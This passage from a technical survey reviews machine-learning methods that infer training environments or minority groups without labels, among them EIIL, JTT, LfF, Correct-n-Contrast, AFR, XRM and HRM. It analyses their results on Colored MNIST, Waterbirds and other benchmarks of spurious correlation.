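The corollary applies most directly to a method that can pick a new worst division for every set of features it considers. EIIL picks one division, against a frozen model. Its gradient penalty also separates the two divisions that the binning argument treats as equal. For a binary classifier with one output and the usual cross-entropy loss, example i contributes

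gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) · fᵢ

to the gradient, where fᵢ is the model's raw output and pᵢ is the probability it gives to label 1. This number is negative if the model classifies the example correctly and positive if it doesn't. Writing qᵢ for the probability of the first environment, the penalty is

(1/N) · ( |Σᵢ qᵢgᵢ| + |Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)gᵢ| ).

The penalty is largest when all the negative terms are in one environment and all the positive terms are in the other, so the search should ideally separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. For a calibrated colour-only model on pooled Colored MNIST, this split gives a penalty of 0.44, compared with 0.09 for the original environments. Splitting by label gives a penalty of zero because the errors and correct predictions within each class cancel. In the binning argument, they fall in different bins and cannot cancel.

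When Creager and colleagues ran the binning version, it also separated errors from correct predictions. It led to 69.0% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, about the same as the gradient version's 68.4%. In practice, EIIL usually avoids the worst consequence of Corollary 1, though not because of the invariance condition itself.

The formula also shows why the reference model shouldn't be too accurate in training. If it classifies every training image correctly, all the gᵢ are negative and the penalty is the same for every division, so the search can't distinguish between them. This fits the results on Waterbirds, where a network can fit the whole training set and EIIL did better with a reference model trained for one pass through the data than with one trained for longer. Creager and colleagues suggest that a network picks up easy features such as the background early in training, which would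 make its early errors especially informative.

### The original results

Creager and colleagues evaluated EIIL on four classification datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments without doing badly on comments that mention particular identity groups. Adult-Confounded is a modified set of 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In its training data, 94% of men and 6% of women have the high-income label, and the test data reverse these figures.

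| Dataset and measure (%) | ERM | EIIL | Method given the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1 | 78.8 | not reported |

The Colored MNIST result drew attention because EIIL did better without environment labels than IRM did with them. The worked example shows how this is possible, but the margin of 2.9 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 2.7 and 2.3 points. Both methods were still less accurate than a model trained on grey images, which reached 72.6%.

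The Waterbirds result is better evidence that the search finds useful environments in photographs. EIIL put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred environment, though it was given no background labels. It closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. EIIL used group DRO settings that Sagawa and colleagues had chosen on the balanced validation set, so some group information entered indirectly.

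The CivilComments result provides little evidence about inferring environments from a biased model. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by the final worst-group accuracy on validation data, and this selected a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label. Its errors are all the comments in the other class, so EIIL divided the data by label and ran group DRO on the two classes. This can still help, since group DRO gives more weight to whichever class has the higher loss, but anyone with the class labels could have done it without a reference model.

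Creager and colleagues tested the method on Adult-Confounded with parts removed to see which ones mattered. The full method reached 79.8% in this experiment, and it still reached 69.2% without the invariance penalty. IRM with randomly assigned environments reached only 17.6%.

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from reweighting. IRM averages the loss within each environment and then adds the averages, so an example in a small environment counts for more. In the Colored MNIST example, weighting the two environments equally makes colour match the label 50% of the time, while shape still matches 75%. Even ordinary training on data weighted this way would favour shape. The absolute scores on Adult-Confounded are optimistic because Creager and colleagues tried 20 settings for each method on the test set and kept the best.

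### When the reference model relies on the right feature

Creager and colleagues tested how EIIL depends on the reference model by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. Shape matches the label more often as the noise decreases, and in the pooled data it is a better predictor than colour when fewer than 15% of the labels are flipped.

EIIL matched or exceeded IRM when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. The reference model had learned shape, so the search made shape look unstable, as in the second half of the worked example. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with one they programmed to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

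Creager and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression problem similar to the one Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM. With an ERM reference model, which relied on the spurious variable, EIIL estimated the weights of the causal variables with a mean squared error of 0.15. IRM's error was 0.67, even though it had the true environments. When Creager and colleagues built reference models that mixed the causal and spurious variables in different proportions, EIIL did well only when the spurious variable dominated.

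EIIL can do harm when ERM has already found the invariant feature, and someone with a new dataset can't tell from the pooled data whether it has. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the kind of shift expected at test time. Such data would indicate which feature is unstable, but collecting them requires some of the knowledge that EIIL was meant to replace. On Waterbirds, ERM uses both bird and background, which shows that a reference model doesn't need to rely only on the spurious feature. But Proposition 1 doesn't apply to such a mixture, and it's unclear how much a reference model can rely on the invariant feature before the inferred environments become misleading.

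### Fairness without demographic labels

EIIL grew partly out of research on algorithmic fairness, where the missing labels are often those of demographic groups. Creager's thesis connects the two through subpopulation shift, since a model's performance on one demographic group is its performance on a test set made up entirely of that group.

The fairness criterion called group sufficiency is almost the same as the invariance condition. It requires E[y | S(x), e] to be equal for all groups e, where S(x) is the model's score. For example, if 70% of the applicants with a certain score repay their loans in one group, then 70% of those with the same score must repay in every other group. Replacing the score with a representation Φ(x) gives the condition that IRM tries to satisfy. So when the environments are demographic groups and the model has a single output, IRM's penalty pushes towards group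 sufficiency. EIIL attempts the same for unrecorded groups. Other fairness criteria can have different requirements. Creager and colleagues cite earlier work showing that equal calibration across groups is often incompatible with demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership.

The closest method in the fairness literature is adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), published by Lahoti and colleagues in 2020. As Creager and colleagues describe it, ARL trains two models together. One makes the predictions, and the other weights the training examples to maximize the first model's loss. ARL relies on losses, while EIIL compares the labels of examples that the reference model treats as similar.

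On Adult-Confounded, ARL reached 61.3%, compared with 78.8% for EIIL. On Colored MNIST, ARL reached 20.7%. The calibration of ARL's scores also differed visibly between demographic subgroups of the Adult-Confounded training data. EIIL brought the calibration curves closer together, but some differences remained. These comparisons favour EIIL to some extent because both datasets reverse a correlation at test time, whereas ARL aims to improve predictions for groups with few training examples, which is a milder kind of shift. Creager and colleagues also caution that better generalization won't fix every kind of unfairness. For example, if an organization trains its model to predict the wrong quantity, dividing the data differently may not undo the harm.

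### Learning transformations instead of assignments

More recent work has tried to learn environments without assigning examples to them. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, create environments by transforming the training data, for instance by recolouring digits. Their method, UAED, learns a probability distribution Π over the transformations. With γ denoting a transformation and θ the model's parameters, it aims to

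minimize over θ and Π: E[ R^γ(θ) ] + η · P(θ, Π) + β · KL(Π ‖ Π₀), with γ drawn from Π.

R^γ is the average loss on data transformed by γ, and P is the penalty of an existing method such as IRM. The last term measures how far Π has moved from a starting distribution Π₀, and η and β set the weights of the two extra terms.

EIIL looks for environments that make the penalty large, while UAED's objective is lower when the penalty is small. The last term is therefore important for keeping Π from settling on a few easy transformations. In Colored MNIST, removing it reduced worst-case accuracy from 72.3% to 67.5%. Matymov and colleagues nevertheless describe the learned environments as maximizing the IRM penalty, which is hard to reconcile with their stated objective.

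The 72.3% compares with 66.8% for IRM on the original environments and 72.2% for IRM on two environments chosen by hand. UAED's distribution centred on environments in which colour disagrees with the label about 35% of the time, compared with 10% and 20% in the original data. But someone must specify colour as the thing to change, and Matymov and colleagues list this need to choose the family of transformations as a limitation. UAED therefore solves a different problem from EIIL, which receives only examples, labels and a reference model. However, Corollary 1 does not apply to UAED, because an example's label cannot determine its environment.

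A similar caution applies to Rotated MNIST, where UAED reached 94.2% in the worst case and IRM 65.8%. UAED trained on digits at all the test angles, while IRM trained on only two of them, so the gain may come mostly from seeing more rotations.

On Waterbirds, UAED combined with group DRO reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.0% for group DRO alone, a figure taken from Sagawa and colleagues. Matymov and colleagues also ran both versions themselves with a smaller network, and worst-group accuracy was 78.0% with or without the learned distribution.

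## Can a model's mistakes stand in for environment labels?

When a model relies on a shortcut such as the background, its mistakes roughly identify the minority groups, where the spurious feature disagrees with the label. EIIL uses these mistakes only indirectly, through its search for environments, while a family of simpler methods uses them directly.

How good the list is depends on how often the model also fails on ordinary examples. A theorem in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which sorts examples into easy and hard ones by a model's errors, covers a simple case. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label. Suppose the reference model misclassifies a fraction ε of these examples and a fraction 1 − ε of the others. The minority share of its errors is then

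(1 − ρ)(1 − ε) / [ (1 − ρ)(1 − ε) + ρε ].

If ε is zero, every error is a minority example. With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, minority examples make up 84% of the errors when ε is 0.01 but only 50% when ε is 0.05. The share falls this quickly because majority examples are so numerous that even a low error rate among them produces many errors.

### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) begins with an experiment on a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit usually has its own colour. When the task was to recognize the digit, a network trained on this data reached 50.3% accuracy on a test set without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to recognize the colour, so that the digit was the misleading attribute, the two networks reached 99.97% and 100%. The paper concludes that a spurious attribute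 does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. In the harmful case, the loss on examples that fit the shortcut soon fell to near zero, while the loss on the other examples rose before it started to fall.

Their method, LfF, trains two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss that makes it more biased, the generalized cross-entropy

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its ordinary gradient, while one with p = 0.04 keeps 20%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it already gets right, which entrenches whatever feature it picked up first.

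The second network minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D),

where CE_B is the first, biased network's loss on the example and CE_D is the second network's. Suppose the second network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6. If the biased network gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.82. If the biased network gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.09. LfF never divides the data into environments, and the weights keep changing as both networks learn.

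### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does not use the special loss. Its method, JTT, trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs T (passes through the data) and collects the training examples that model misclassifies, the error set. JTT then trains a new model on a dataset containing each error-set example λ times and every other example once. The first model stays biased only because training stops before it can fit the minority examples.

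Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues used the true groups to check what the error set contained. On Waterbirds, it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these images made up only 19.1% of the set. The published figures for the other groups imply that about 27% of the set were landbirds on water and just over half were waterbirds on water, which are majority examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suspect that the model misses waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class, with 23% of the training images.

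Removing the extra waterbirds from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's success seems to come from rebalancing the classes. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group made little difference (86.0%), so the mix of groups matters far more than the particular images.

Keeping the error set fixed also helps. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues recomputed it from the second model's errors every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. One plausible reason is that minority examples leave the set as soon as the second model learns them, and the model then starts to forget them. An older approach, which minimizes the loss at each step on whichever fraction of the data the model fits worst, has a similar weakness. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in that fraction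 swung between 1% and 10% during training.

### Correct-n-Contrast

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) also restrains its first model but uses the output differently. The method, CnC, trains this reference model with early stopping or strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes memorization harder. It then treats the model's predictions as guesses at the spurious attribute.

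For a given training image, the anchor, CnC picks two kinds of comparison image. Positives have the same class as the anchor but a different prediction from the reference model. Negatives have a different class but the same prediction. If the anchor is a waterbird on water that the reference model classifies correctly, a typical positive is a waterbird on land and a typical negative is a landbird on water. The second model minimizes an ordinary classification loss together with a contrastive loss,

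−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ],

averaged over the positives. Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's representations of the anchor, the positives and the negatives, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as waterbirds on different backgrounds move closer together and as different birds on the same background move apart.

Zhang and colleagues justify this with a bound. Within a class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is at most a constant times the average distance between the groups' representations, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow. Their experiments also show that most of the method's gain comes from using the reference model's predictions. When they chose positives and negatives by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as ERM's, compared with 88.5% for the full method.

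The predictions don't have to be perfect. The reference model identified the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and the person's gender in 84.0% of CelebA images. But worst-group accuracy falls as the predictions get worse. On a version of Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues started from the true colours and gave each a 25% chance of being replaced by a random one. CnC's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%, and JTT's from 78.4% to 43.6%.

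### Automatic feature reweighting

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the first model doesn't need to be deliberately biased if its errors come from data it hasn't trained on. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains an ordinary model to convergence on 80% of the training set and examines its predictions on the other 20%. A network can memorize an image of a waterbird on land after seeing it many times, but this does little to help it classify a new one. Pezeshki and colleagues later described AFR's first network as trained for only a few iterations, which doesn't match the published algorithm.

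AFR then freezes the network except for its last layer and retrains that layer on the held-out 20%. Example i gets a weight proportional to

β · exp(−γ p̂ᵢ),

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first model gave to the correct class, β is one divided by the number of examples in that class, and γ sets how much poor predictions count. With γ = 4.4, an example at p̂ = 0.05 gets about 60 times the weight of an example of the same class at p̂ = 0.99. At this setting the four Waterbirds groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is fairly close to balanced. An additional penalty keeps the layer near its original weights.

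Retraining one layer can only work if the frozen layers already represent the bird as well as the background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives some evidence that they do. In its tests, each image joined two pictures, one of them spurious. Networks learned the other picture well even when the spurious one matched the label in 99% of images. When it matched in every image, they relied on it alone and scored 0% on the worst group.

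AFR did less well on CelebA because its weights never came close to balancing the groups. The second-worst group was 14 times larger than the worst and took most of the extra weight. The same problem applies to other methods that reweight by errors. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, and it couldn't balance the groups either. With weights computed from the true groups, the same retraining reached 86% accuracy on the worst group, compared with AFR's 82%.

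### Why the stopping point matters

Methods that use training-set errors must collect them during a limited period of training. Early on, the errors include many examples that the network hasn't learned yet. Later, the network memorizes the minority examples and the errors disappear, although it still relies on the shortcut for new images. *FairDropout* (2025) reports this memorization on CelebA, where accuracy on the minority group was much higher in training than at test. JTT worked well on Waterbirds when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse with fewer or more.

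Pezeshki and colleagues tested how much the first model's stopping point matters. They divided Waterbirds into groups by that model's errors and ran group DRO on them. Worst-group accuracy was 79% with exactly the right stopping point and 68% without early stopping. ERM scored 61%, so 11 of the 18 points gained over ERM depended on early stopping.

Finding that point normally takes validation data with group labels. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. LfF's dropped from 78.0% to 44.1%, well below ERM. These methods train without group labels, but someone still has to know the groups to tune them. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose, since anyone with such labels could use them to retrain the last layer directly.

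That objection is weaker when labels are very scarce. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, five labelled Waterbirds images were enough to tune AFR, while retraining the last layer on the same five overfitted and did worse than ERM. JTT needed more labels, since its accuracy held with 119 labelled validation images but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

The more recent *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags examples by how a model responds to perturbed inputs after training has converged, then uses these flags to rebalance the training data. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many images as there were minority examples. The result comes from one run on one dataset, without a matched comparison to earlier methods.

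### Cross-Risk Minimization

Pezeshki and colleagues designed Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM) to work without group labels or a carefully chosen stopping point. It trains two networks, called twins, each on a random half of the training data, so every example has a held-out prediction from the twin that didn't train on it.

Holding out data isn't enough on its own. An ordinary network classifies about 62% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, so a division by its errors would leave more than half of these images with the majority. XRM therefore makes the twins more biased than ordinary training would, by changing the training labels as it goes. At each iteration it takes the class that the held-out prediction favours, along with the probability p of that class, and replaces the example's label with that class with probability

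(p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1),

where n is the number of classes.

Twin B never trains on the images in twin A's half. If one of them shows a waterbird on land and B predicts "landbird" with p = 0.9, the two-class formula gives (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8, so there is an 80% chance that XRM relabels the image as a landbird. The chance would be 20% at p = 0.6 and zero at p = 0.5, which protects the labels from the near-random guesses of an untrained network. If B's prediction stayed at 0.9, the original label would have less than a 1% chance of lasting three iterations. The replacement has no effect when the held-out prediction agrees with the current label, and a changed label can change back later.

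Relabelling removes a counterexample to the background rule. Twin A now trains on a picture of land labelled "landbird", so it relies more on the background. Its predictions for B's half then follow the background more closely, and XRM relabels more of B's minority examples. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber. They checked its effect on images that joined a digit, the spurious part, to a piece of clothing. With the digit removed, an XRM network's outputs hardly varied from image to image, while an ERM network's still varied somewhat with the clothing.

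XRM chooses the hyperparameter setting that leaves the most labels changed from the originals at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten settings per dataset and discarded any run in which the twins misclassified a whole class. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group accuracy. The rule is reliable only if confident held-out mistakes come from a shortcut, because a network that is confidently wrong for another reason also produces many changed labels.

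The last step is the cross-mistake rule:

e(x, y) = 1 if either twin misclassifies (x, y), and 0 otherwise.

The rule needs the original labels, because by this point the altered ones mostly agree with the twins' predictions. The short program in the paper overwrites the training labels and then applies the rule to the altered ones, so anyone who copies it needs to save the originals first. Group DRO or a similar method can then train a new model on the groups formed by class and inferred environment. XRM also infers environments for the validation set, so this final method can be tuned without human annotations. XRM takes about as long as one round of ordinary training.

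The inferred environments may not match the ones people would name. PACS contains images in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. When Pezeshki and colleagues pooled three of the styles, XRM divided the houses largely by style but put every dog in the same environment. An invariant learner still did almost as well with these environments as with the true styles, and clearly better than with random environments.

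### Four versions of Colored MNIST

XRM cannot get around the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues, and Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate this with four versions of Colored MNIST. The versions vary in whether shape or colour is the invariant feature and in which of the two predicts the label better. In every version, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time at test time. The oracle is a hypothetical model that uses only the invariant feature.

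| Version | Invariant feature | Shape matches label (pooled) | Colour matches label (pooled) | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

CMNIST and MCOLOR have the same pooled distribution, and so do the two inverse versions. XRM beats ERM whenever shape is invariant and loses to it whenever colour is, regardless of which feature predicts the label better. This is because a network learns colour faster than shape, and XRM is built to discard whatever a network learns fastest. Someone with only the pooled data could not tell which method to use.

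The sizes of the gaps are less reliable than their direction. A method that uses only pooled data should learn the same model on both datasets in a pair. Suppose a model predicts the class that shape and colour both indicate when they agree, and follows shape in a fraction a of the images where they disagree. Its test accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65a on CMNIST and 0.85 − 0.75a on MCOLOR. ERM's scores correspond to an a of 0.42 on CMNIST and zero on MCOLOR, and XRM's to 0.94 and 0.37. Something besides the pooled distribution, perhaps the hyperparameters or the length of training, must therefore have differed between Pezeshki and colleagues' runs. But Lin and colleagues' ERM scores for the same pair both give an a of about 0.07. If XRM had followed shape as often on MCOLOR as it did on CMNIST, it would have scored about 0.15 on MCOLOR.

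### Are shortcuts always learned first?

The methods in this family share a bet that the network learns the spurious feature before the invariant one, or at least relies on it more. There are theoretical reasons to expect this in some datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a model in which the spurious feature grows faster at the start of training if

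βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and invariant features and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature must be at least 1.11 times as strong as the invariant one. At α = 0.85 it must be 1.43 times as strong. The condition is most likely to hold for a simple, conspicuous feature that is almost always right in training, such as the background in Waterbirds.

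The order of learning can also be less clear-cut than these methods need. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a spurious feature about as complex as the invariant one can still slow the learning of the invariant feature considerably. A dataset can therefore contain a harmful shortcut without there being an early phase when the network has learned only that shortcut. The paper also reports that assuming two separate phases can make debiasing methods fail completely, and it lists LfF and JTT among the methods that rely on this assumption.

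A feature isn't spurious just because the model clearly learns it first. In MCOLOR, the easy feature is the right one. Nam and colleagues describe their assumption as a form of human knowledge that takes little effort to provide. That seems fair, because a person who uses one of these methods is stating that the obvious pattern in the data is the wrong one. This is easy to judge for birds and backgrounds, but much harder when nobody knows what the network has learned.

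### Minority, mislabelled or merely hard

An example can also end up in the error set because its label is wrong. Suppose the background agrees with the true label in 95% of examples, and 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. A model that predicts only from the background misclassifies the minority examples with correct labels, which are 4.5% of the data, and the majority examples with flipped labels, which are 9.5%. About two thirds of the error set is therefore mislabeled, and JTT would train its second model on many copies of those mislabeled examples. Even if only 5% of labels are flipped, half of the error set is mislabeled.

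*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) describes this problem in methods that retrain the last layer on an error set. Training the first model with a noise-robust loss doesn't solve it, because a model that is better at ignoring wrong labels still makes predictions that differ from them, so the mislabelled examples still enter the error set. The paper instead corrects the labels first, using each example's nearest neighbours. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) uses the model's uncertainty, rather than its errors, to look for minority examples.

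Timing doesn't separate mislabeled examples from minority examples either. Nam and colleagues point out that networks learn examples with random labels late, as they do examples that conflict with a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, a 2023 method for noisy labels that, like XRM, trains two networks on separate parts of the data. CrossSplit treats a confident held-out mistake as a sign that the label is wrong, while XRM treats it as a sign of a minority example, and we can't tell from the mistake alone which is right.

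This problem does not show up on Colored MNIST, even though its labels are noisy, because mislabelled images are no more likely than others to have the wrong colour. The errors of a colour-only model are therefore 25% noise, the same as the whole dataset. A method can do well on this benchmark and still fail when the model's errors include mislabelled majority examples as well as minority examples.

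Other examples are correctly labelled but difficult. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction. Only 2.2% of JTT's error set there came from the worst group, compared with 1.0% of the training data. When Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the twins did well on planes against blue skies and deer against green landscapes but made mistakes on less typical pictures. This exposed a correlation with background colour, but a picture can be unusual in many ways, and the error set doesn't show which one caused the mistake.

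Label noise within the minority groups has the opposite effect. If someone labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, the label agrees with the background and the image never enters the error set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test of this kind, which corrupts up to 60% of the labels in minority groups and leaves the other groups clean. At that rate, a model that relies only on the background would misclassify 40% of the minority examples, so its errors would miss most of the images they are supposed to find.

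## Can environments and invariant features be learned together?

EIIL and XRM fix their division of the data into environments before they train the final model, so the final model cannot correct a bad division. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), the method of Liu and colleagues, instead starts from a rough division and then improves the environments and the features in turn. It has to work this way because each task depends on the other. Useful environments differ in how the spurious features relate to the label, so finding them requires knowing which features are spurious, but the standard way to learn which features are spurious is to compare environments.

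### The invariance set and the maximal invariant predictor

For a collection of environments E, the invariance set contains every representation Φ(X) that satisfies

H[Y | Φ(X)] = H[Y | Φ(X), E],

where H is conditional entropy. For a binary label, this is the same as the invariance condition. The maximal invariant predictor is the member of this set with the most information about the label:

S = arg max I(Y; Φ), over all Φ in the invariance set,

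where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing Φ reduces uncertainty about Y.

Adding environments can remove representations from the set of invariant representations but never adds any. If the environments are too few or too coarse, the set still contains representations that fail in other environments. In Liu and colleagues' cat and dog example, the two training environments, e₅ and e₆, are mixtures of the finer environments e₁ to e₄.

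| Environment | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | In water, signed by Irma | On grass, signed by Eric |
| e₂ | On grass, signed by Eric | In water, signed by Irma |
| e₃ | In water, signed by Eric | On grass, signed by Irma |
| e₄ | On grass, signed by Irma | In water, signed by Eric |
| e₅ | 90% from e₁, 10% from e₂ | 90% from e₁, 10% from e₂ |
| e₆ | 90% from e₃, 10% from e₄ | 90% from e₃, 10% from e₄ |

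Requiring invariance across e₅ and e₆ rules out the signature but allows the background, whereas requiring it across e₁ to e₄ allows only the animal. In this example the animal determines the class, so the background adds no further information. If the animal were sometimes hard to make out, the background would add information, and the maximal invariant predictor for e₅ and e₆ would include it.

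Liu and colleagues therefore aim to find environments with the smallest possible invariance set. Taken literally, this goal has the same flaw that Lin and colleagues found in EIIL. In Colored MNIST, no feature fully determines the label, so dividing the images by label would leave the invariance set empty, excluding even the digit's shape. HRM avoids this division in practice because its clustering step optimizes a different objective.

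### How HRM alternates between the two tasks

HRM works on data in which each column is either invariant or spurious. It learns a mask M with one gate, between 0 and 1, for each column. The mask splits the input into an invariant part Φ = M ⊙ X and a spurious part Ψ = (1 − M) ⊙ X, where ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. For the photographs, the correct mask is 1 for the animal and 0 for the background and signature.

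The first step divides the data into K clusters. Each cluster j has its own regression function fⱼ, which predicts the label from the spurious part, so a cluster collects examples in which Ψ and Y are related in the same way, even if the examples look nothing alike. The objective is to

minimize over f and q: −(1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ),

where qⱼ is the share of cluster j and hⱼ is a normal density for the label, centred on fⱼ(ψᵢ) with variance σ². HRM fits this mixture by expectation-maximization, which alternates between computing each example's probability of belonging to each cluster and refitting the regressions with those probabilities as weights. For example, suppose two clusters are equally large, σ is 1, and their predictions for an example miss its label by 0.5 and 2. The example then belongs to the first cluster with probability 87%. HRM uses the final probabilities to assign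 each example to an environment.

The second step learns the mask and a predictor with parameters θ, treating the clusters as environments:

minimize over θ and M: meanₑ(Lᵉ) + α · (expected number of open gates) + λ · trace(Varₑ(∇θ Lᵉ)).

Here Lᵉ is the predictor's loss in environment e. The last term penalizes differences in the loss gradient across environments. If a larger weight on a column would lower the loss in one environment and raise it in another, closing that column's gate removes the conflict. The α term also closes gates on columns that contribute little.

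HRM then recomputes Ψ from the new mask and returns to the clustering step. In the first round it has no mask, so it clusters on all of X.

### Simulations with one pass and with the full loop

Liu and colleagues first tested HRM on simulated regression data with ten columns. They created a spurious correlation by selection, keeping each generated point with probability

|r|^(−5·|f − sign(r)·v|),

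where v is the value of the spurious column and f is the part of the label that the invariant columns determine. With r = 1.9, they kept every point where v equals f, about 20% of those where the two differ by 0.5, and 4% of those where they differ by 1. The training set had 2,000 points, 95% of them selected with r = 1.9 and 5% with r = −1.1, which gives a weak correlation in the opposite direction. The ten test environments had values of r from −3 to 3.

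| Method | Environment labels | Mean error | Standard deviation across environments | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | None | 0.507 | 0.102 | 0.613 |
| IRM | Given | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one pass | None | 0.488 | 0.078 | 0.577 |
| HRM, full loop | None | 0.449 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

Most of the gain comes from repeating the steps. A single pass reduced maximum error relative to ERM by only about a fifth as much as the full loop did. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the training correlation from r = 1.5 to r = 2.3, ERM's maximum error rose from 0.524 to 0.690, while HRM's stayed at about 0.46. But these data suit HRM because the spurious feature is in a separate column.

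In a second simulation, the spurious columns are effects of the label, with noise that varies between environments. The first three environments are for training and the other seven for testing. The table shows the error in the first and last environments.

| Method | Nine invariant columns, one spurious: first / last | Five invariant columns, five spurious: first / last |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 / 0.689 | 0.238 / 0.980 |
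| EIIL | 0.075 / 1.884 | 0.043 / 3.512 |
| IRM, given the labels | 0.306 / 0.392 | 0.287 / 0.504 |
| HRM, one pass | 1.060 / 1.430 | 0.455 / 0.533 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.317 / 0.320 | 0.316 / 0.335 |

With one spurious column, a single pass did worse than ERM in all ten environments. Its error was high even in training, which suggests that it discarded useful columns. With five spurious columns, it did worse than ERM only in the three training environments. The full loop recovered in both cases, so a poor first division does not always ruin the result. With one spurious column, the loop's error stayed between 0.314 and 0.322, close to the minimum of 0.3 set by label noise.

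Liu and colleagues also tested HRM on real data on car insurance, income and house prices, and it did best in 16 of the 18 test environments. For house prices, they trained on homes built between 1900 and 1920 and tested on newer ones. HRM beat IRM, which used the two decades as its environments. Two neighbouring decades may differ too little to reveal what changes later, so this result may be weak evidence about the value of labels in general.

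### What the theorems guarantee

HRM's theory assumes that invariant features exist and adds two further assumptions. Assumption 2.2 states that the relation between the spurious features and the label can change arbitrarily from one environment to another. This covers all possible environments, so it doesn't ensure that the training data contain enough variation to learn from.

Assumption 4.1 concerns pairs of training environments, such as two hospitals. Suppose one model uses only the spurious features and another uses both spurious and invariant features. Under the assumption, the second model's advantage over the first is at least as large when both are trained in one hospital and used in the other as when both are trained and used in the same hospital.

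Colored MNIST violates this assumption as stated. In its first environment, shape adds 0.123 bits of information about the label beyond what colour provides. When the models trained there are used in the second environment, shape adds only 0.078 bits. However, the proof only needs to compare this second number with the information shape adds in the environment where the models are used, which is 0.070 bits.

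That proof shows that two environments differ at least as much in how the spurious features relate to the label as in how all the features together relate to it (Theorem 4.2). This is why HRM leaves the invariant features out of its clustering. In Colored MNIST, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environments, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is 0.064 bits for colour alone and 0.056 bits for colour and shape together. Clustering on colour alone should therefore be only slightly easier.

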